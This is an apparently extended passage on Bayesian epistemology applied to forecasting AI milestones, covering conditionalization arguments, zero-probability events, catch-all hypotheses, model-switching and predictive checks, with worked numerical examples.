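Checking for conservation of expected evidence would not have revealed the refusal to update, because a forecaster who never updates always passes. If they plan to say 20 per cent whether or not AI reaches the milestone, their expected future forecast is 20 per cent, the same as today's.

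### Arguments from accuracy

Many philosophers want a justification that depends on getting closer to the truth rather than on money. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, provide one. As Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, set it out, the argument has these premises:

- The forecaster's prior probabilities obey the rules of probability.
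- The forecaster will learn exactly one of a list of possible facts, such as "milestone reached" or "milestone missed", and nothing more.
- A plan assigns a new set of probabilities to each fact on the list.
- The measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper, as the Brier score is.
- A rational forecaster chooses the plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy, judged by the prior.

From these assumptions, Greaves and Wallace prove that the forecaster should plan to conditionalize. Before the deadline, the invented forecaster gives the breakthrough an even chance if AI reaches the milestone. In that case, a forecast of q has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 + (q − 0.5)², which is lowest when q is 50 per cent. Forecasting 20 per cent instead adds 0.09 to the expected penalty in the one case in ten where the milestone occurs. Over both outcomes, the expected penalty is 0.150 for a plan to conditionalize,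 0.159 for a plan to stay at 20 per cent if AI reaches the milestone but drop to 16.7 per cent if it doesn't, and 0.160 for a plan to say 20 per cent whatever happens.

Pettigrew and Briggs argue that this makes failing to conditionalize a bad bet, but not an inconsistency. A lottery ticket is a bad bet too, and some people win. They therefore use dominance: one set of opinions dominates another if it is more accurate however things turn out. They consider a whole strategy, made up of the prior and the plan for changing it, and assume the following about inaccuracy:

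- The total is the sum of the inaccuracies of a person's separate opinions.
- A small change in a probability never causes a sudden jump in its inaccuracy.
- The inaccuracy of an opinion depends only on the probability given and on whether the claim is true.
- The measure is strictly proper.
- The inaccuracy of a strategy is the inaccuracy before the evidence plus the inaccuracy after it.

One argument for conditionalizing relies on a proof that for every strategy that does not conditionalize, there is one that does and is more accurate in every possible case. The argument's last premise is that it is irrational to adopt a strategy if another is more accurate in every case and no third strategy is more accurate than that one in every case.

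The table below applies the idea to three of the hypothetical forecaster's opinions and lists their Brier penalties. The third opinion is conditional on AI reaching the milestone, so it receives no penalty if AI doesn't reach it.

| | Plan to stay at 20% | A better strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the milestone | 10% | 10.8% |
| Probability of milestone and breakthrough | 5% | 2.48% |
| Probability of the breakthrough after the milestone | 20% | 23% |
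| Penalty if there is no milestone | 0.0125 | 0.0123 |
| Penalty if there is a milestone but no breakthrough | 0.8525 | 0.8492 |
| Penalty if both occur | 2.3525 | 2.3396 |

The better strategy wins in all three cases, though by small margins. It conditionalizes, since its forecast after the milestone is 2.48 divided by 10.8, or about 23 per cent. It stays fairly close to the stubborn forecaster's 20 per cent rather than moving to 50, and it gives up the earlier opinion that the milestone would be strong evidence. Moving to 50 would not beat staying at 20 in every case, because 20 is closer to the truth if the breakthrough never comes.

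The dominance argument therefore rules out the combination of saying 50 per cent in advance and planning to say 20. The forecaster can meet this requirement by changing either number, so philosophers call it wide-scope. Under a narrow-scope requirement, the 50 would be fixed and the forecaster would have to move to it. Greaves and Wallace's argument supports a narrow-scope requirement on plans, because it evaluates every plan using the forecaster's actual prior.

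Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem. Their claim that nothing can dominate a coherent strategy that conditionalizes fails when some possible evidence had a prior probability of zero. The part of the theorem that counts against a planned refusal to update is correct, and Nielsen gives a simpler proof of it.

### When the news is untidy

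Both kinds of argument assume that the forecaster can list the possible news in advance and that no two items on the list could both be true. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the betting theorems need this assumption. AI news rarely satisfies it. For example, a forecaster might hear only that a system reached the milestone, or might hear that it did so within the official time limit, and both reports could be true.

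Learning of an event can also be different evidence from the event itself. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) notes that a person carries out a plan for E only on learning E, so the plan should perhaps use P(H | one learns E) rather than P(H | E). If companies kept quiet about the achievements they considered most likely to lead to the breakthrough, hearing of a milestone would be weaker evidence for the breakthrough than the milestone itself, and a forecaster would be right to update less than P(H | E) suggests.

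Horowitz goes further and argues that conditionalization is a bad plan, and is better understood as a good disposition for responding to evidence. In one of Horowitz's examples, a friend is choosing a pet. The friend will buy a red salamander if you think the pet is one, buy a spotted salamander if you think it is one, and flip a coin if you are neutral. If you learn only that the pet is a salamander, it seems rational to give each colour 50 per cent. Yet a plan to become certain that it is red would make you perfectly accurate. Judging plans by the accuracy of their results can therefore favour believing something for no good reason. This complication is small for most AI forecasters, because the breakthrough does not depend on what they believe, but it could matter for someone whose forecasts move large investments.

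### Coherence across time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that what someone ought to believe now depends only on their present state of mind. On his view, people don't have to be consistent with their past selves, and should treat their earlier beliefs much like someone else's.

Hedden compares Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without any new evidence, with a conference in Frankfurt where physicists disagree with one another. Most people would call Frank irrational but not the conference. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists at the conference may reasonably disagree when they have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same as he changes his mind.

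One of Hedden's arguments concerns memory. A traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a coin toss. The guardians replace every memory of the sea route with a false memory of the mountains, but leave mountain travellers' memories unchanged. Someone who goes by the mountains is certain of this on the way. On arrival they should drop to 50 per cent, because they would have the same memories either way. But they have learned nothing new, so under conditionalization they would remain certain. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. If a forecaster has forgotten the reasons for an old forecast of 50 per cent, that forecast is something like a colleague's forecast given without reasons. It is worth taking into account but is not binding.

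Hedden also replies to the Dutch strategy by comparing the forecaster before and after the milestone to the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best by their own lights and both end up worse off. The earlier and later forecasters each accept bets that look good at the time, and together they lose money. Nobody concludes from the dilemma that one of the prisoners must have irrational beliefs. Drawing that conclusion about two stages of one person's life assumes that a person has to be consistent over time, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Pettigrew and Briggs admit that someone who cares only about accuracy at each moment can resist their argument in a similar way, and that they do not know how to settle the dispute.

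Hedden's view offers less support for refusing to update than it might seem to. Hedden would replace conditionalization with the rule that people should always hold the probabilities their present evidence supports, and claims that any body of evidence supports just one set. For someone who gains evidence and never loses any, this rule produces exactly the same changes as conditionalization. So if a forecaster has learned only that the milestone was reached, the earlier conditional probability of 50 per cent and the present forecast of 20 per cent cannot both be right.

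Many Bayesians deny that evidence always singles out one set of probabilities, and Hedden concedes that no short list of formal rules has identified it. Hedden also describes a weaker alternative, under which people may change their minds but should not plan, or be disposed, to abandon their present probabilities. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising substitutes of this kind for conditionalization do not work, and proposes another.

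### Changing one's mind without a plan

A forecaster may have sincerely expected to move to 50 per cent after the milestone, then found the case for it weak when the day came. The Dutch strategy does not work against this person. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that no Dutch book exists against someone who chooses new probabilities only after learning the evidence, by whatever method. To guarantee a profit, the bookmaker must know the updating rule beforehand. If the forecaster might go to either 20 or 80 per cent, a bookmaker who sells the ticket at 0.50 and later has to buy it back at 0.80 will lose money.

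Pettigrew and Briggs compare such changes of mind to buying cinema tickets in the morning and selling them to a friend at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying them would have been cheaper, but each choice seemed best at the time, and changing one's mind is not irrational. They still think a forecaster's earlier and later probabilities ought to match as a pair, and deny only that holding the earlier one obliges the forecaster to adopt the later one.

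Showing that a forecaster is obliged to carry out a good plan requires a further principle, that it is irrational to abandon a plan that allowed for everything that has happened since. This principle is plausible for the hypothetical forecaster, who foresaw the milestone and said in advance what it would mean. It is less plausible if the forecaster thought about the matter only briefly.

Unplanned changes can also become predictable. If a forecaster said before each of the last five milestones that it would be important, and after each that it was not, a bookmaker can reasonably expect the same next time. The bookmaker's profit would then be likely, though not certain, whether or not the forecaster admits to having a rule.

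### Reconsidering after the event

People are especially likely to choose a conditional probability hastily when the condition is a milestone they consider improbable, because few people think hard about what would follow from something they don't expect to happen. When it does happen, they may find that their old P(H | E) was a guess, and have to judge how good the evidence is already knowing that the milestone was reached.

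Philosophers know a form of this difficulty as the problem of old evidence. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised it with the example of Mercury, whose orbit slowly turns in a way that Newton's theory could not fully explain. Astronomers had known of this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for it, and many physicists found the argument very powerful. But if scientists already know E, then P(E) is 1, and so is P(E | H). Bayes' rule becomes

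P(H | E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

The evidence apparently cannot support the new theory. Similarly, after a medal, a forecaster cannot use their current probabilities to measure how strongly the medal favours one explanation over another, because the medal is certain under every explanation.

One answer is to use the probability one would have assigned to the evidence if one had not known it. Glymour doubts that such a number always exists. Urbain Le Verrier calculated Mercury's anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb obtained a substantially higher value around 1890, and Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's result by a different method in 1912. Belief in the anomaly grew over decades, so there is no single date just before people learned of it. Forecasters can face the same problem when AI approaches a milestone through a series of near misses. But forecasters who wrote down a probability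 beforehand are better off than Einstein's contemporaries.

Another answer is that physicists in 1915 already knew about Mercury's anomaly but learned that Einstein's theory implied it, and that discovery raised their confidence. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey developed this idea, which requires dropping the usual assumption that a rational person knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Glymour agrees that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what counts, but denies that the connection is simply logical implication. Colin Howson later argued that Garber's approach cannot solve the problem and that ordinary Bayesian methods can.

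Whichever solution is right, people learn by thinking as well as by observing. Suppose that after the milestone our forecaster notices something that was already true: a computer can solve most of the test problems by routine calculation, without much of the flexible reasoning the breakthrough would require. Conditionalization applies to someone who learns E and nothing more, but this forecaster has also learned an argument. Refusing to move to 50 per cent may then be reasonable, because the forecaster chose that figure before knowing the argument.

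### Moving the goalposts

Some people also argue after the event, but do so by changing what counts as evidence to avoid the consequences of what they have seen. Their final probabilities may be as coherent as those of someone who has honestly reconsidered. Glymour warns that one can make almost any inference look Bayesian by choosing suitable degrees of belief, and that nothing is gained by doing so. To tell the two apart, one has to look at how the forecaster arrived at the new opinion and what else they are willing to change.

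Honestly correcting one probability means changing others. Suppose the invented forecaster decides that P(H | E) should have been 20 per cent all along, but still thinks that missing the milestone would have meant 16.7 per cent. The original forecast was then too high and should have been 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 16.7, or 17 per cent. The milestone raises this corrected forecast by three percentage points. The forecaster can avoid even this small update by saying that a miss would also have left the forecast at 20 per cent, but must then stop treating missed milestones of this kind as grounds for scepticism. If the mistake was to overrate mathematical tests in general, the forecaster should also revise what they expect to conclude from the next one.

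How much an objection should count also depends on how hard the forecaster looked for it. Suppose that, looking back, the forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that the original judgement was sound, in which case the forecast should now be 50 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it was mistaken, in which case the forecast should be 20 per cent. The weighted average is 44 per cent. A forecaster determined to find a plausible objection might succeed 90 per cent of the time if the judgement was mistaken and 60 per cent of the time if it was sound, so finding one should lower the forecast only to about 42 per cent. But if the forecaster discovers something that would turn up only 5 per cent of the time had the judgement been sound, such as having misread the rules of the test, the forecast should fall to about 25 per cent.

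Forecasters who check their reasoning only after unwelcome results will find mistakes in only one direction. They can check for this bias by asking whether they would have looked as hard for a flaw if AI had missed the milestone.

A new theory about why the milestone was unimportant needs its own support. Eells argues that if someone designs a theory to explain a piece of evidence, that evidence does not confirm it. Any support must come from elsewhere, such as the theory's simplicity or independent evidence. The Alignment Forum's *Problem of Old Evidence* makes the related point that Einstein's theory is too compact for him to have built in Mercury's orbit as a special case. The theory that AI does well where a computer can easily check the answers is similarly short. It predicts rapid progress in some fields and slow progress in others, so later results could count against it, whereas a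 list of reasons why each past success was a special case predicts very little.

To outsiders, a forecaster who is updating correctly can easily look like one who is refusing to update. The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* considers someone who becomes steadily more worried about AI in small steps. These steps can be what conditionalization requires, though critics may say that the person should notice the trend and jump to the end of it. Suppose the person believes there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will discover how to make advanced AI safe, at a random time in the next ten years, and that otherwise there will be a catastrophe. Without a discovery, the probability of catastrophe would rise gradually, to 53 per cent after one year, 67 after five and 91 after nine. A discovery at any point would reduce it to zero.

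The same post accepts that other people who move slowly are only delaying a conclusion they should already have reached. If someone's doubts about dangerous AI rested on one obstacle, they should make the whole update when that obstacle disappears. Forecasters seldom publish their full reasoning, so observers can rarely tell from a sequence of forecasts alone whether someone is following a model or resisting the evidence. A conditional forecast published before the milestone at least shows what the forecaster then thought the milestone would mean.

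## Events given zero probability and surprises that discredit the model

A forecaster can follow Bayes' rule after a disbelieved event only if they gave the event some probability beforehand. If they were certain that AI would not reach a milestone and it does, they have no conditional forecast to use. A forecaster who gave the milestone a probability of 0.1 per cent does have one, but may suspect that the model that produced that figure was wrong.

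### Why zero is permanent

Suppose a forecaster spreads their timelines for a milestone evenly over the years 2035 to 2060. This gives every earlier year a probability of zero, whether or not the forecaster meant to rule those years out. If AI reaches the milestone in 2027, then for any hypothesis H

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0 / 0

which has no value. Multiplying instead of dividing doesn't help. The equation P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E) becomes 0 = P(H | E) × 0, and every possible value of P(H | E) satisfies it. The Dutch strategy argument cannot narrow the choice either, because the guaranteed loss is proportional to P(E).

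A hypothesis with a probability of zero has a different problem. Bayes' rule does give an answer, but always the same one:

P(H | E) = 0 × P(E | H) / P(E) = 0

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. But three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, would raise a hypothesis from a probability of one in a million to about even odds.

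The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving a probability of 0 only to claims that are logically false, and 1 only to claims that are logically true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese should get a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because someone who gave it zero could not be persuaded by any number of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese.

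Cromwell's rule leaves open how small the probability should be. A hypothesis that starts at 1 per cent needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, while one at one in a million needs a ratio of about a million. A forecaster who assigns a one-in-a-million chance to the years before 2035 has obeyed the rule but will still be very hard to persuade.

### Planning for the impossible

Some questions about zero-probability events have sensible answers. If a dart with an infinitely fine tip is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the chance that it hits any particular point is zero. Yet if you learn that it hit one of two points, it seems right to give each a probability of 50 per cent, and the ratio definition of conditional probability cannot produce that answer.

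The philosopher Karl Popper's solution was to start with conditional probabilities instead of deriving them. A Popper function gives P(A | B) a value directly, even if B has a probability of zero. The ordinary probability of A is then its probability conditional on something trivially true. The values still have to obey a multiplication rule:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

Economists use a closely related tool, the conditional probability system, which Roger Myerson developed for game theory in 1986 from an idea of Alfréd Rényi's. Game theorists need something like it because a player still has to form beliefs after an opponent makes a move to which the player had given zero probability.

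*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) proves that every conditional probability system is equivalent to an ordered list of beliefs. The person keeps the first belief unless it gave zero probability to what has happened. In that case, they move down the list to the first belief that gave it a positive probability and apply Bayes' rule to that one.

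Their example is a coin that someone believes will land on heads or tails, with a 50 per cent chance of each. The next belief on their list is that it lands on an edge, with a 7/8 chance of a normal edge and a 1/8 chance of a worn one. The last is that it lands on one of two precisely marked spots. If the person learns only that the coin didn't land on a face, they become certain it landed on an edge. They consider the marked spots only if they learn it didn't land on an edge either.

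An AI forecaster could write a similar list, naming the theory they would adopt if their main one proved impossible. But few people plan carefully for something they are certain will not happen. Most forecasters who say "zero" probably mean something like "less than one in a thousand". Bayes' rule then works, but the result depends heavily on the small probability they gave to being wrong.

### The catch-all hypothesis

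The catch-all hypothesis is the claim that none of the forecaster's explicit models is right. Suppose a forecaster is 95 per cent confident in a model of AI progress that gives a milestone a 0.1 per cent chance. They keep the other 5 per cent for the catch-all, and guess that the milestone has a 10 per cent chance if their model is wrong. If AI then reaches the milestone, the calculation is:

- Explicit model: 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095%
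- Catch-all: 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%
- P(catch-all | milestone) = 0.5 / (0.095 + 0.5) ≈ 84%

The forecaster started out almost sure that the model was right and ends up fairly sure that it is wrong. They also should never have forecast 0.1 per cent, because their overall probability for the milestone was 0.595 per cent, most of which came from the possibility that the model was wrong. Someone who gives the catch-all 5 per cent, and the event 10 per cent under it, cannot coherently forecast less than 0.5 per cent for the event, however low a probability their model gives it.

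The 84 per cent depends on two guesses. If the forecaster had kept only 1 per cent for the catch-all, its probability would have risen to about 50 per cent. If they had kept 5 per cent but thought the milestone had a 1 per cent chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability would have risen to about 34 per cent. The second guess is especially hard to make because the catch-all covers every theory the forecaster has not thought of, and nobody can calculate how likely those theories make the milestone on average.

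The vagueness becomes more serious after the event, because the forecaster now gives 84 per cent probability to a catch-all hypothesis that makes no definite predictions. Suppose they divide it into two theories, that AI is improving quickly at everything and that this particular test was unusually easy for machines. They then forecast a different milestone, in biology, giving it a 60 per cent chance if AI is improving quickly at everything and 10 per cent otherwise. If broad improvement accounts for four fifths of the catch-all, the forecast is about 44 per cent. If it accounts for one fifth, the forecast is about 18 per cent. The original milestone doesn't help the forecaster choose between these figures, because it had the same 10 per cent chance under both theories.

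In *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, Bordley (1993) proposes a way to make decisions when the list of possible events includes "something unforeseen". The decision-maker ranks the features of events by how much they matter and finds the foreseen events that share the most important features with the unforeseen one. They then value each option by averaging its value over those events. In effect, each foreseen event gains some probability from the surprises that would resemble it. If a government gives a 10 per cent probability to surprises that would resemble both steady and rapid AI progress in the ways that matter most, it adds 5 percentage points to the probability of each.

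This is useful for planning, but only for surprises that resemble something the planner has already imagined. For the rest, Bordley assumes that every option would turn out equally well, so those surprises don't affect the decision. That would be a bold assumption for AI, since some options might leave much more room to change course than others.

### Replacing the prior after a surprise

Many people respond to a shock by dropping their old model altogether. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes this behaviour with what he calls the Hypothesis Testing model:

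1. A person has several possible priors, each of which amounts to a theory of the world, and a "prior over priors", which gives the probability that each is the right one. They adopt the most probable theory and set the others aside.
2. They also have a threshold, such as 2 per cent.
3. When news arrives, they check how probable it was under the adopted theory. If its probability was above the threshold, they keep the theory and update it by Bayes' rule.
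4. If its probability was at or below the threshold, they reject the theory. They go back to the prior over priors, update that by Bayes' rule, and adopt whichever theory is now the most probable. They then update this theory on the news.

Suppose someone has three theories of AI progress. For simplicity, assume that once they know which theory is true, learning whether the milestone happened would not change their probability for the breakthrough.

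| Theory | Initial probability | Chance of the milestone | Probability after the milestone | Chance of the breakthrough by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 1% | 12% | 10% |
| Steady progress | 30% | 5% | 29% | 30% |
| Fast progress | 10% | 30% | 59% | 80% |

A person who follows Ortoleva's model starts with the theory of slow progress and gives the breakthrough a 10 per cent chance. The milestone's probability under that theory was 1 per cent, below the threshold, so when the milestone happens they switch to the theory of fast progress and raise their forecast for the breakthrough to 80 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian with the same opinions averages over all three theories and moves from 23 to 57 per cent.

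Ortoleva's model can also produce too small a change. If the theory of slow progress had given the milestone 3 per cent, it would have passed the test. The person would have stayed at 10 per cent, while the Bayesian would have risen from 23 to 48 per cent. A small difference in the probability that one theory gave the milestone can therefore determine whether the person changes their forecast enormously or not at all.

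Ortoleva considers it realistic that people use one theory at a time. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Ortoleva (2010) gives the example of an investor who relies on a single economic model until a financial crisis that was very improbable under that model. Working out the consequences of many models takes a lot of effort, and people may dislike reminders of how little they know. Simple theories can also predict better, because complicated ones are more likely to fit accidents in the data.

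With a threshold of zero, a person in Ortoleva's model follows Bayes' rule whenever it applies, and the model also specifies how they update after zero-probability events. Dominiak and colleagues show that their ordered lists are a special case of this version. The two approaches can still give different results, because a person in Ortoleva's model chooses a new theory partly by how well it predicted the news.

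In the coin example, the prior over priors might give 1/2 to the theory that the coin lands on a face, 1/3 to an edge and 1/6 to a marked spot. If the person learns only that the coin didn't land on a face, they adopt the edge theory and give the worn edge a 1/8 chance. If they learn that it landed on neither a face nor the normal edge, the edge theory scores 1/3 × 1/8, or 1/24. This is less than the marked-spot theory's 1/6, so they adopt that theory and give the worn edge no chance, even though the extra information ruled out only the normal edge. With an ordered list, they would have become certain that the coin landed on the worn edge.

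Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, objects that Ortoleva's model rules out almost nothing. The threshold can be close to 100 per cent, and the prior over priors can be chosen so freely that the model fits nearly any pattern of updating. Even a low threshold can lead a forecaster to reject models too often, because something improbable always happens. Every bridge hand is extremely unlikely, and so is the exact score that a particular company's system gets on a particular day. A forecaster who applied the test to outcomes described in this much detail would reject every model. The forecaster needs to choose the test in advance, so that the total chance of rejecting a sound model is small.

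### Evidence nobody foresaw

In Ortoleva's model, a person can describe all the possible news beforehand, even if they ignore most of it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) covers news that nobody could have described beforehand because they lacked the concepts for it.

In Piermont's example, a patient gives disease A a 1/2 chance and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then tells the patient that researchers have discovered two variants of C, and that the patient's tests rule out one of them. The patient had never heard of the variants, so they had not assigned a probability to this evidence. Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient first divides the old probability of C between the two variants, then conditionalizes as usual. If they divide it evenly, each variant gets 1/8, and ruling one out leaves A at 4/7, B at 2/7 and C at 1/7.

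A different division would give different results, but C cannot rise above 1/4, and A must remain twice as probable as B because the news did not count against either of them. Anything the patient had given a probability of zero must stay at zero.

The limits almost disappear when the evidence has no connection with the person's old categories. Suppose a forecaster has only ever considered whether the breakthrough will arrive by 2040, then learns of a kind of training method they had never imagined. None of their old probabilities bear on how the method relates to the breakthrough. Under extended Bayesianism, they can then adopt any new forecast, as long as possibilities at zero stay at zero. Piermont calls such evidence a paradigm shift and thinks this freedom is appropriate.

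People seem to handle the milder cases reasonably well. Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues found in an experiment that when an unforeseen change left parts of the old world in place, participants did not systematically alter the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. AI milestones that forecasters named years ahead were not unforeseen in Piermont's sense, but the method by which AI reaches a milestone may be, and a forecaster could learn more from that method than from the milestone itself.

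### Doubting how the evidence arose

For an ordinary Bayesian, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. A milestone that has an 8 per cent chance of occurring if progress is fast, and 2 per cent otherwise, supports fast progress as strongly as one with chances of 0.8 and 0.2 per cent. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, consider a person who gives up this property but keeps the other main features of Bayesian updating. They prove that this person must act like a Bayesian who does not fully trust the stated likelihoods and gives some probability to another account of how the evidence arises.

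One of their examples is a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. If the sibling texts all the time, the request seems genuine. If the sibling normally calls, the message is so improbable that a scam may be a better explanation, even though the likelihood ratio for a genuine request is the same in both cases.

The table shows the probability of fast progress after the milestone, calculated with their formula. The forecaster initially gives fast progress a 20 per cent chance and has 90 per cent trust in their own likelihood estimates.

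| Alternative account | Likelihoods of 8% and 2% | Likelihoods of 0.8% and 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete trust) | 50% | 50% |
| Milestone has a 20% chance whether or not progress is fast | 38% | 24% |
| Milestone has a 20% chance if progress is fast, and none otherwise | 56% | 79% |

In the middle row, the alternative might be that the organisers made the test too easy. The less probable the milestone was under the original estimates, the more the forecaster suspects an easy test, and the less they learn about AI progress. Noor and Yang prove that people underreact to surprises in this way exactly when their alternative account makes the evidence uninformative. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which participants updated less when the evidence was rarer, even though its likelihood ratio was the same.

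The bottom row shows overreaction, which happens when the alternative account makes the milestone stronger evidence than the forecaster had thought. Noor and Yang prove that, in this model, an alternative account can cause overreaction to surprises for some sets of likelihoods but cannot cause it for all of them.

A sceptic who barely changes their estimate after an astonishing result and an enthusiast who changes theirs a lot may both be following Bayes' rule. They disagree about what else could have produced the result, and they can make progress by naming specific explanations that other people can check, such as an easy test or a leaked answer sheet. There is also a risk of circularity, because a person who suspects that the evidence is less accurate than its source claims will distrust it most when it contradicts a strong belief, and so on average will become more confident in what they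 already thought.

### Can a prior be rich enough?

The person Noor and Yang describe never has to abandon Bayes' rule, because their doubts are already part of their prior. Strict Bayesians recommend this approach for surprises in general. If some result would make you give up your model, you must already think the model could be wrong, and your prior should include that possibility. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff took this approach to its limit with a prior that gives some weight to every computable theory and more weight to simpler ones. It covers a very wide range of surprises, but no computer can calculate it.

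Weinstein shows how hard it is to write a sufficiently rich prior by hand. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair must still give heads 50 per cent after 100 heads in a row. If they allow for a biased coin, a long sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails will convince them that the coin is fair and the next flip is 50–50, even though anyone watching would expect the alternation to continue. They can add alternating coins to the prior, but there will always be another pattern that it omits. Weinstein compares this to making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the game begins.

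As a compromise, Weinstein proposes that people should mostly follow Bayes' rule but occasionally replace their model when it fails a test. This exposes them to a Dutch book, but the guaranteed loss cannot exceed the probability they originally gave to ever replacing the model, multiplied by the most they could lose on bets made after replacing it. If that probability is 5 per cent and they risk no more than $100 on those bets, the guaranteed loss is at most $5.

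Other statisticians think that criticising a model is a separate job from updating within it. *Posterior Predictive Checks* quotes George Box's 1980 argument that Bayesian methods are for estimating quantities on the assumption that a model is adequate, and that testing this assumption takes other methods. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) defend a similar view in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They argue that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the models under consideration, so it cannot reveal that all of them are poor.

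Their alternative is a predictive check, in which the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and looks for systematic differences from the real data. An AI forecaster could use their model to simulate the past two years a thousand times. If only three simulations contained as many milestones as really occurred, the model would have failed, even if the forecaster had nothing to replace it with. The pattern of the failure can suggest a repair, since a model that was wrong only about mathematics needs a different change from one that was wrong about everything.

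Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their own research on American elections. They began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it fitted the survey data badly, so they let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

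Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that the checks are necessary but thinks they should lead back to Bayesian estimation. There are many ways to measure how badly a model fits, and an analyst who wants to reject it can keep trying measures until one does. A check can also fail to reject a model that fits badly. Kruschke fits a straight line to data that curve slightly upwards. On one reasonable measure of curvature, data simulated from the fitted line were at least as curved as the real data 11.6 per cent of the time, which is too often to reject the line. But when Kruschke added a curvature term to the model and estimated it by Bayesian methods, the estimate was clearly above zero.

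*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that when none of a person's models is true, some other methods of updating can choose between them better than Bayes' rule. These results concern people who respond less strongly to news than Bayes' rule requires, so they don't justify overreacting. The paper also includes an example of overreaction, in which an outcome occurs two thirds of the time and a person has one theory that gives it a 90 per cent probability and another that gives it 10 per cent. If they change their beliefs by slightly more than twice the Bayesian amount each time, the beliefs swing wildly and may never settle.

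### After a 0.1 per cent event

These positions lead to different advice for the forecaster whose catch-all rose to 84 per cent. A strict Bayesian would tell them to accept the figure and divide it among specific theories, using the weights those theories deserved before the milestone. Doing this in advance would have been better, because the forecaster would not yet have known which theories the result would favour. Box, Gelman and Shalizi would attach little importance to the 84 per cent. They would advise the forecaster to find the assumption that made the milestone seem nearly impossible, build a model without it, and check the new model against the rest of the record. Kruschke would add that the forecaster should estimate the changed assumption by Bayesian methods instead of picking a new value.

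Weinstein's advice is mainly about what the forecaster should do before the event: decide which results would make them replace the model, keep the total probability of those results low, and limit how much they would stake on forecasts made after a replacement. If forecasters took Ortoleva's model as advice, they would adopt the best remaining theory outright. That is simple, but it discards the other theories when the forecaster has just learned how wrong a favourite theory can be.

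The strict Bayesians have the stronger argument about the period immediately after the event. Building and checking a new model may take months, and people who rely on the forecaster will want a number sooner. The catch-all calculation provides one, although it is only as good as the guesses behind it. The model-checkers are more convincing about what should happen next, because updating cannot produce a theory that nobody has written down. For the biology milestone, the forecaster could immediately publish the range of 18 to 44 per cent and say that it depends on whether AI is improving at everything or the test was easy. The forecaster could then narrow the range by looking at how the same systems do on tests that the new theories were not designed to explain.

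## How far an update on a milestone carries to the breakthrough

After working out what a surprising milestone implies about AI progress, a forecaster still has to decide what it implies about the breakthrough. That depends on how the milestone is related to the breakthrough. The milestone may be a necessary step toward the breakthrough, or a sign of general progress that also makes the breakthrough more likely. AI may also have reached the milestone by a route that leads no closer to the breakthrough.

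### Necessary steps

A milestone is a necessary step if the breakthrough cannot happen without it. The AI Futures Project forecasts two events, the Automated Coder and the later "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), and the first is close to a necessary step for the second. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Software engineering is one of those tasks, so TED-AI can hardly arrive before the Automated Coder.

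Let M mean that AI reaches the milestone by a certain date, and B that the breakthrough happens by the same date. If the milestone is necessary, every future that contains B also contains M, so

P(B) ≤ P(M)

For the same reason, "B and M" is true in exactly the futures where B is true. The definition of conditional probability then gives

P(B | M) = P(B and M) / P(M) = P(B) / P(M)

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 2 per cent chance and the breakthrough, which requires the milestone, a 0.5 per cent chance by the same date. If AI reaches the milestone, their probability for the breakthrough has to rise to 0.5/2, or 25 per cent. The two original numbers determine the size of this update, even if the forecaster finds the milestone unimpressive. This fiftyfold rise is the largest that any 2 per cent event can produce. If the date passes without the milestone, the probability of the breakthrough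 by that date falls to zero.

Someone who wants to stay near 0.5 per cent must give up one of the two figures or the claim that the milestone was necessary. Giving up that claim may not help much. If 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage points came from futures in which the breakthrough happens without the milestone, the other 0.4 came from futures that include it, and the forecast should still rise to 0.4/2, or 20 per cent.

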